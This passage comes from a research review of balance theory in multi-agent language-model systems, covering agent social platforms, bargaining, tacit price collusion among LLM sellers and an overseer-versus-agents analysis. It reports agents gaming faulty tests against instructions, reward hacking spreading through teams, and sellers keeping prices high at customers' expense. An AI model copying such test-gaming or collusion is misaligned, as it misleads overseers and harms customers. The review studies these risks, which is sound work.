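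The agents' preferences would be more informative than their final coalitions. An experimenter could give all the agents the same skills and check whether agent A's willingness to join agent B depends on how B has treated A's friend C.

### Deals that leave one agent out

In bargaining games, a coalition can gain by making an outsider worse off. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get as many points as possible for its own group. One representative chose an offer and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

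GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, each in two versions under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback would have. When the vote had to be unanimous, only two offers passed, and both benefited all three groups.

The payoffs and the voting rule explain the two-against-one majority deals without structural balance, even though such a deal resembles a balanced triad in which two friends have a common enemy. The prompts gave the representatives no history of friendship or enmity, and changing the voting rule was enough to eliminate the deals.

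Ali also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B in 60 games that required unanimity. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone. In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The proposer could have offered a plan giving them 57, 47 and 50, but chose one giving them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback.

In 54 of the 60 games, proposers made offers that would have harmed one group, and that group's representative always voted no. When proposers also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, they made such offers in 29 games. An observer who counted these offers as hostile acts would see much less hostility in the second condition, although the only change was that proposers were shown a count they could have worked out from the payoffs they already had.

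## Communities on agent-only social platforms

No experiment described so far had more than 64 agents. Social platforms built for language model agents have tens of thousands, so they could show whether large populations split into opposing camps. Most of the evidence comes from two platforms, Chirper.ai and Moltbook. Chirper.ai, which opened in 2023, resembles X. People write a character description, and the platform runs the agent without further human input. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, resembles Reddit, and people connect their own agents to it.

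Researchers have found communities on both platforms, meaning groups of agents that interact more with one another than with everyone else. But nobody appears to have published a signed analysis of either platform, so it is unknown whether these communities are hostile to one another.

### Similar agents on Chirper

*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) studied Chirper's first 28 days, when it had 33,299 agents running mostly on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The agents formed communities mainly by language. Those that posted in English also showed a weak tendency to form communities around similar content. The correlation between the similarity of two agents' posts and how often they engaged with each other never exceeded 0.024.

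These English-language communities did not clearly become more separate over time. Their modularity, which measures how far ties are concentrated within communities, fell from 0.50 after one week to 0.38 after four, but a related measure, assortativity, rose from 0.54 to 0.61.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers about a year of activity on the platform, including 32,000 agents and 7 million English posts. Hashemi and Macy converted each agent's posts into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then measured how similar the agents' lists were. Members of a community in the follow network were on average 1.22 times as similar to one another as to random agents outside it.

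Hashemi and Macy also report that, on average, an agent was 1.91 times as similar to the agents it followed as to those it did not. They describe this as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, but their appendix shows that the figure is a ratio of similarities, not probabilities.

Some of this similarity may come from which posts the agents saw. According to He and colleagues, each agent's feed included posts it had searched for, posts by agents it already followed, popular posts, and random posts. An agent that searched for posts about cats would therefore see more posts by cat enthusiasts, and could end up following them without preferring them to other agents.

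The similarity between agents that followed one another also rose about sixfold over a year of connection. Shared character descriptions cannot explain the rise, because it also appeared among 4,805 agents that had no description. Hashemi and Macy consider it consistent with social influence. But they do not report a comparable figure for unconnected agents, and Chirper's agents may have been growing more alike in general. Their posts became easier for an AI-text detector to recognise as machine-written over time.

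Overall, the Chirper results fit attraction between similar agents, which does not require anyone to react to a third party.

### Political division on Chirper

Hashemi and Macy also looked for political sides. They used a language model to classify posts and found 1,988 agents with clear leanings, 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative. The table compares follows among these agents with figures from human networks.

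| Measure | Chirper | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Follows between the two sides, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Follows within a side, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Polarisation (how one-sided an agent's follow ties are) | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |
| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Most of the high polarisation score probably reflects the large share of liberals, who made up 84% of these agents, rather than a division into camps. If the score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for ties to one side only, agents that formed ties without regard to politics would score at least 0.69.

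Group size also limits the second measure. There are so many liberals that 74% of follows would stay within a side by chance, and the ratio could not exceed 1.36 even if no agent followed anyone on the other side. So Chirper's lower figure is not evidence that its agents sorted themselves less than people do.

The first and last measures seem to conflict. Follows between the sides were only about a third as common as the group sizes would predict, which suggests strong separation. But assortativity, as usually defined, also adjusts for how many follows each side takes part in, and a value of 0.13 means that follows between the sides were only 13% rarer than expected after that adjustment. Both figures could be right if conservative agents had few follows of any kind. Publishing the number of follows within and between the sides would settle this.

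Agents also seemed divided over humans. Hashemi and Macy scored each post about humans as 1, 0 or −1 and averaged the scores for each agent. The averages clustered near both extremes, but an agent with only one such post must score 1, 0 or −1, so some of this clustering may come from agents that rarely discussed humans. Ninety-one agents used the hashtag #KillAllHumans, which names a common enemy, but humans were not members of the network. Hashemi and Macy also did not test whether the agents who disliked humans were hostile to those who defended them.

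### Why follows cannot reveal enemies

A follow is at best a positive tie. An agent that does not follow another is far more likely never to have come across it than to dislike it.

The appendix to Hashemi and Macy's paper mentions balance theory when it discusses triangles in the follow network, but it measures the clustering coefficient, the share of an agent's contacts who are also connected to each other. This was lower on Chirper than on Facebook and similar to Twitter. About 43% of follows were mutual, which is also similar to human platforms.

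Every triangle of follows consists of three positive ties, so the balanced share would be 100% however the agents behaved. Treating each missing tie as hostile would not solve this problem. Chirper's network of mutual follows had 23,616 agents and 223,713 ties, so more than 99.9% of pairs had no tie, and at least 99.7% of all triads would count as three mutual enemies. The network would then have almost perfect clustering balance and almost no structural balance, but only because most agents were strangers.

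Clusters of friendly agents do not show which agents are hostile to each other. *Testing for Balance in Social Networks* (2018) finds that negative ties between people look much like random ties and lack the clustering typical of friendships. Two close-knit communities might therefore have no conflict with each other, and most conflicts might occur within them.

A simulation can record dislikes and still fail to represent hostility between agents. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) had 30 agents discuss climate change for 15 rounds and vote on one another's posts. Tie strength ranged from 0 to 1, with no value for enmity. Any interaction either strengthened a tie or left it unchanged, and only silence gradually weakened it. An agent that attacked another every round would therefore keep its tie at full strength.

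### What dislikes, unfollows and replies could add

Chirper's agents could dislike posts and unfollow other agents, so researchers could build a signed network from the platform's records. He et al. combined follows, likes, dislikes and mentions into a single count of engagement, which makes two agents that constantly disliked each other's posts look like close friends. Hashemi and Macy list dislikes and unfollows among the available actions but do not analyse them as ties.

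A dislike is the most direct sign of hostility, but it is a reaction to one post. Repeated dislikes of the same author's posts on different subjects would be better evidence of a negative tie. An unfollow ends a positive tie without necessarily creating a negative one, since the agent may have lost interest. An unfollow followed by dislikes or hostile replies would be more informative.

An analyst can use replies to identify enemies only if they separate a reply's tone from its target. Suppose one agent complains that spam is ruining a forum and another replies that the spam is unbearable. A sentiment classifier would mark the two agents as hostile to each other because the reply is negative, even though they agree and have a common enemy.

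Once ties are labeled positive or negative, researchers could study agents that saw agent B publicly attack agent C. Structural balance predicts that agents who follow C will then dislike B's posts more often, and that agents who have repeatedly disliked C's posts will dislike B's less often. Chirper's feeds included some randomly chosen posts, so researchers may be able to limit the test to posts the agents had not sought out.

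### Little open conflict on Moltbook

Moltbook has downvotes, but its agents barely use them. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected from Moltbook's first 40 days. Posts received 19,340 downvotes, equal to 0.6% of their upvotes, and comments received only 1,084. On Reddit, downvotes are typically 10–20% of all votes. A classifier trained on human debates labeled only 0.01% of the relations between comments and posts as conflicts.

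The shortage of downvotes may reflect the agents' instructions more than their attitudes. Moltbook agents regularly download a checklist from the platform and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Agents might therefore downvote much more if the checklist included a step for it, and researchers could then test whether their choice of targets fits balance theory.

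Most agents also had little chance to make lasting friends or enemies. Only 3.3% of the links between agents were reciprocated. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% were inactive for at least the last two days of the data. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), a separate analysis of replies, reports reciprocity of 19.7%, which is still low for a social network.

Negative language was much more common than open disagreement. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) classified about 20% of nearly 1.5 million comments as negative. When a post or comment was negative, about 30% of the replies were also negative, 53% were neutral and 17% were positive. Some of these negative replies may be attacks and others may be shared complaints. The classifier labelled only tone, so the results do not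 distinguish them.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for conflict between agents more directly, in data on 148,000 agents. It found little, and agents usually withdrew from hostile exchanges. But when conflict appeared early in a thread, more was likely to follow. This could be due to balance, if agents joined in to defend their friends, or to imitation of a hostile tone. Recording who attacked whom in each thread would help to separate these explanations.

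The closest thing to a common enemy was a flood of automated posts for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in forums devoted to other subjects, and 34% of them were complaints. Some complaints came from forums that the flood had never reached. The agents who complained agreed that the automated posts were a nuisance, but the study does not show that this made them friends.

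### Communities and triads on Moltbook

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) analysed replies among 17,417 agents in Moltbook's first week. The reply network divided into communities more sharply than a null model that preserved each agent's number of contacts.

Those communities need not be alliances. In Feng and colleagues' data, 85.6% of agents took part in only one forum. Agents that post in the same forum will mostly reply to one another, which alone would produce separate communities.

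Hou and Ji also counted triads, but did not record whether ties were friendly or hostile. In a sample of 5,000 agents, nearly every kind of connected triad was rarer than the null model predicted, but the whole network was more clustered than predicted, so the evidence on triangles is mixed. Since each reply can be friendly or hostile, a triangle of replies could be any of the four kinds of signed triad.

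### Networks that models are asked to generate

Researchers can also prompt a model to generate a social network among people described to it. The result shows which friendships the model predicts, whereas a platform records what agents did over time.

Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, draw explicitly on balance theory. They gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same 50 fictional people, each with a gender, age, race, religion, political affiliation and set of interests. They varied the language of the prompt, the country it described and the method of choosing friends, producing 192 networks in all. There were four methods:

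- **Sequential:** the model plays one person at a time and picks friends from the full list.
- **Local:** the model does the same, but sees only 12 randomly chosen people.
- **Global:** the model assigns all the friendships at once.
- **Iterative:** the model sees the current network and revises it over three rounds.

Kilaru and colleagues compared sequential networks generated by GPT-4.1-mini with real social networks and random ones. The clustering coefficient was 0.61 in the generated networks, 0.45 in the real ones and 0.19 in random networks with the same density as the real ones. Modularity was 0.50 in the generated networks and 0.38 in the real ones. Kilaru and colleagues suggest that the models learned a tendency towards balance from human text.

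The sequential method is poorly suited to showing structural balance. The model chooses each fictional person's friends without seeing anyone else's choices, so it cannot favour a friend of a friend or avoid a friend's enemy. Kilaru and colleagues note that reasoning about triads is possible in principle only when the model does not choose each person's friends separately.

Similarity can produce the same clustering. Suppose 19% of all pairs among 50 people are friends. If the friendships are random, the clustering coefficient is about 0.19. If the people belong to three groups of nearly equal size and choose friends at random within their own group, the coefficient is about 0.59, even though nobody considered a third person when choosing friends.

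In the generated networks, similar people were much more likely to be friends. The list contained 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so about 49% of friendships would be within a party by chance. In the comparison of prompt languages, average scores implied that 77% to 88% of friendships were within a party. Political affiliation usually had the strongest effect, but when the model assigned all the friendships at once, age most often did.

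These networks contain only friendships, and Kilaru and colleagues did not count triads. A fairer test would show the model the same two people in two versions of a network, once with a friend in common and once without, and ask whether they would become friends. This would still test only whether friends of friends become friends. Testing the rest of balance theory would require the model to name the people each person dislikes as well.

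## What camps would mean for collusion and stability

Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of someone they should be serving or competing with. Agents on good terms may find it easier to collude, but they may also do useful work together more easily. Each pattern of ties could therefore help or harm the people who rely on the agents:

| Outcome | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
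|---|---|---|
| One friendly bloc | Agents share information and cooperate | Nobody objects to a mistake or a harmful agreement |
| Two camps | Each camp has a reason to expose the other | Conflict wastes resources and biases judgement |
| Persistent imbalance | Some agents stay on good terms with both sides | Decisions may take longer |

Imbalance may slow decisions in human groups. Vaccario and colleagues describe a study of European parliaments by Fontan and Altafini, who found that governments tended to take longer to form when relations between parties were further from balance.

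### An overseer and three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C work under an overseer, who may be a person or another model. An agent's tie to the overseer is positive if it treats the overseer as a partner and negative if it treats the overseer as an opponent. The six ties among the four can have 64 combinations of signs, and only eight are balanced. In all eight, two agents are friends if they agree about the overseer and enemies if they disagree:

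| Agents that side with the overseer | Ties among the agents |
|---|---|
| all three | all friendly |
| two | the two are friends and both are enemies of the third |
| one | the other two are friends and both are its enemies |
| none | all friendly |

Structural balance predicts that all three agents will befriend one another if they all treat the overseer as an opponent, and also if they all side with it. So we can't tell from the agents' friendly ties alone whether they are working for or against the overseer.

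The prediction also assumes that the agents stay hostile to the overseer. If all six ties start hostile, uniting the three agents against the overseer takes three changes. Two changes are enough for balance if one agent sides with the overseer and the other two befriend each other. Clustering balance requires no changes, because it allows everyone to remain an enemy of everyone else.

Suppose that B and C are friends who collude against the overseer, while A is friendly to all three. A then belongs to two unbalanced triads, one with the overseer and B and one with the overseer and C. If B and C stay hostile to the overseer, structural balance predicts that A will drop either the overseer or both B and C. Dropping the overseer is easier because it takes one change instead of two. But A's easiest choice depends on which side C takes. If C were instead loyal to the overseer and hostile to B,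 A could restore balance by dropping B alone.

Language model agents often avoid choosing between two friends who are enemies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran Cisneros-Velarde's experiment with agents that had to infer relations from conversation. An agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the imbalance but kept both friendships. However, none of those agents was an overseer, and nobody asked an agent to report a friend. An agent that stays friendly with both sides might warn the overseer or say nothing, so an experiment on collusion would have to record what the agent reports as well as whom it likes.

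### Collusion as a pattern of attacks

Joinet and Olarte (2026), in *Collusion Relations and their Applications to Balance Theory*, connect balance to a property that they call collusive. They write xRy for "x attacks y", where an attack can be anything from criticism to enmity. The relation R is collusive if, for any agents x, y, z and w,

if xRy, xRz and wRy, then wRz.

In other words, two agents that share one target must share all their targets.

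The same definition can apply to friendship, with each agent's list of friends in place of its list of targets. Joinet and Olarte's main theorem on balance covers complete networks with mutual ties, in which every agent also counts as its own friend:

*The network has structural balance if and only if both the friendly relation and the hostile relation are collusive.*

For clustering balance, only the friendly relation has to be collusive.

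To see why, first suppose the network is balanced. Everyone in a camp then has the same friends, namely the members of that camp, and the same targets, namely the members of the other camp. Both relations are therefore collusive. For the converse, check the two unbalanced triads:

- **Three mutual enemies, x, y and z:** x and z both attack y, and x also attacks z. If hostility were collusive, z would have to attack itself, which the definition of the network rules out.
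- **Two enemies, x and y, with a common friend, z:** x and y both like z, and x also counts as its own friend. If friendship were collusive, y would have to like x, but they are enemies.

Neither triad can occur if both relations are collusive, so the network is balanced.

"Collusion" here means only that agents have matching targets. They need not communicate, reach an agreement or harm a customer. Joinet and Olarte extend the theory to one-sided attacks and give an example in which agent 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3 and 3 attacks 1. No two agents share a target, so the relation counts as collusive even though no agent has an ally. Sellers that jointly overcharge their customers may never attack one another, in which case their hostile relation is empty and counts as collusive by default. The theorem can help to detect camps but not price-fixing, because the sellers' relation would also be empty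 if they charged fair prices.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Tacit collusion means that sellers hold prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) builds on a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-4 sellers reached such prices without communicating. Lee put four sellers in each market and varied which models ran them. The models were the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, set to use as little reasoning as each provider allowed.

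The sellers set prices simultaneously for 200 periods. Each saw everyone's prices and its own sales and profits for the previous 20 periods. Lee told them to maximise long-run profit and gave them no way to communicate. The competitive price, at which no seller could gain by changing only its own price, was 1.33. The monopoly price, which would maximise their joint profit, was 2.05.

The table shows averages over the last 50 periods of 20 runs. The collusion index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The consumer index is 1 if customers are as well off as at the competitive price and 0 if they are as badly off as under a monopoly.

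| Sellers | Price | Collusion index | Consumer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
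| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.85 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

A low collusion index can result from overpricing as well as from competition. In the all-GPT markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that the sellers lost customers and profit.

Mixing models did not reliably help customers. The collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller of each kind was much more competitive, but pairing Gemini with Claude produced the highest index of all.

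Much of this is explained by the models' opening prices and how rarely they changed prices later. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods, and then both models nearly stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%. In the markets Gemini shared with DeepSeek, DeepSeek charged about six cents less and earned more, but customers still paid far more than the competitive price. Sellers can therefore take business from one another while all of them overcharge.

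In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which differences between sellers make high prices harder to sustain. The sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers told "patient" sellers to value future profits almost as much as present ones, and "impatient" sellers to consider only present profits. The table gives averages over ten runs.

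| Sellers | Price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | $1.47 | 10% |
| Two, one of which cannot see its rival's prices | $1.58 | $1.47 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | $1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

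Keppo and colleagues report smaller differences for the last three rows (36%, 11% and 3%) because they compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, so the table uses a separate competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from their demand formula at its standard settings. At those settings, $2.00 is also the monopoly price for three sellers. The groups of five never settled on a price, and their figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round. Adding sellers beyond the third still weakened collusion, but prices fell less far towards the competitive level than the published percentages suggest.

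### Why high prices need no common enemy

A seller that cares only about its own profit can have good reason to keep prices high. Suppose that the sellers would respond to any price cut by charging the competitive price forever. Keppo and colleagues use a standard result for this case. Keeping the high price is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (π_cut − π_high) / (π_cut − π_comp),

where δ is the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's, and the three profits come from cutting the price, keeping it high and competing. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one period, then earn 0.08. The threshold for that price cut is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. The formula contains profits and patience but no friendships or enmities. Keppo and colleagues' sellers often gave avoiding a price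 war as their reason for keeping prices high, which fits this account, although stated reasons may not be the real ones.

Structural balance adds little to this explanation. When prices settled in Lee's markets, all four sellers typically charged the same price to the cent, whereas balance predicts that four sellers who see one another as rivals will form two camps. An analyst could treat the network as balanced by calling the sellers friends with a common enemy, the customer, but could not predict from that label whether they charged 1.41 or 2.08.

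How sellers receive information and set prices can also change the outcome. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that sellers could sustain high prices against copies of themselves when they read a full price history and set one price each period. When sellers instead worked from summaries and periodically chose a set of prices and a probability for each, prices moved towards the competitive level. The researchers avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law.

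### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy one another's misconduct without any agreement. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

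Most of the 17 preregistered experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

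Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The effect depended heavily on the task. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% within three rounds if honest agents stayed silent, while on another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

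Vaid proposes two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and the cheat itself shows other agents a method that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports the first explanation. The second would help explain why 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

Neither explanation involves a common enemy, and the agents' relationship with the cheater seems to have mattered little. Among agents working alone, an anonymous piece of cheating code raised the number of cheats from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Attributing the code to a teammate made no further difference. Closed triads did not visibly help cheating spread either. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours and 34% in randomly linked networks, but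 with only 12 networks the difference may be due to chance.

An experimenter could test whether balance plays any part by attributing the same accepted cheat to a friend in one version and an enemy in another. Balance predicts that agents would copy the enemy less, whereas agents that copy the cheat only because it works would copy it equally in both versions.

The group biases that Flint et al. observed also arose without an enemy. Their agents met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. Above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. Flint et al. call such biases "collective misalignment", by which they mean a gap between individual and group preferences, not necessarily a conflict with human values.

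### Conflict between states and ties between firms

Research on states suggests that opposing camps of agents, if they formed, could make conflict worse. According to Vaccario and colleagues, Saperstein argued that states provoke wars when they mechanically apply the rule "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", because doing so builds coalitions against a common target.

Incentives can escalate conflict even if alliances never change. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model by König and colleagues in which armed groups choose how hard to fight. A group fights harder when its enemies are stronger and less hard when its allies are stronger. The model reproduced measures of violence in the Second Congo War. Jackson and Nei let alliances change and showed that no network of alliances is both stable and free of war unless trade makes it costly to attack a partner. For agents, the equivalent of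 trade might be work that neither camp can finish without the other.

Camps may also be hard to undo. Among states, balanced triads last longer than unbalanced ones, particularly since the Second World War. But unbalanced triads show little tendency to break up or become balanced. So an overseer should not expect internal tension to break up a group of colluding agents.

Firms show similar persistence. Among biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms between 1996 and 2006, collaboration and conflict each led to more of the same and less of the other. Vaccario and colleagues report that the industry separated into collaborative and conflictual segments. They suggest that firms were moving away from unbalanced triads rather than towards balanced ones.

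The sign of a tie between firms, friendly or hostile, does not show whether customers benefit. A research partnership may produce a better drug, and an antitrust suit may lower prices.

### Rival camps as a check on collusion

The main argument for rival camps is that an agent has more reason to expose an enemy's misconduct than a friend's. Hostility might also stop bad behaviour from spreading. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model in which agents adopt a behaviour once enough of their friends have, but never if an enemy already has. In this model, hostile ties shrink or prevent large cascades. However, with the same number of hostile ties, a behaviour spreads further when the network is more balanced, presumably because a camp has no hostile ties inside it to stop the spread. Camps could therefore stop cheating from spreading between them but not within them.

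If the agents split into two camps and the whole network, including the overseer, is balanced, the overseer must belong to one camp and be an opponent of the other. An overseer on good terms with both camps would form unbalanced triads, because its friends would be enemies of each other. Using rival camps as a check therefore works only if the overseer's ties resist the pressure towards balance. Some agents did stay friends with two agents who were feuding, which suggests that such ties can last, but this is also a reason to doubt that stable camps would form.

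Rivalry also does direct harm. Hostile groups usually managed the shared fishery much worse than friendly ones, and Wikipedia editors in opposing camps seem to have judged contributions by who wrote them. Agents in rival camps might likewise make false accusations or ignore true ones. Lee's sellers show that competitors can keep prices high even while undercutting one another.

Some of the benefits attributed to rivalry may come from independence, which doesn't require hostility. Lee's most competitive market contained four different models, and in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, pairing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered prices. In Vaid's experiments, one warning from an honest teammate had a large effect if it came early enough. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, but 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

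An experiment could separate the effects of rivalry from those of independence by giving a third agent evidence about whether two others had cheated. The experimenter would vary whether the third agent was their friend, a stranger or their rival, and whether it ran on the same model as they did. In half the cases, the two would be innocent. If rivalry is a useful check, rivals should report more real cheating than strangers do, without making more false accusations.
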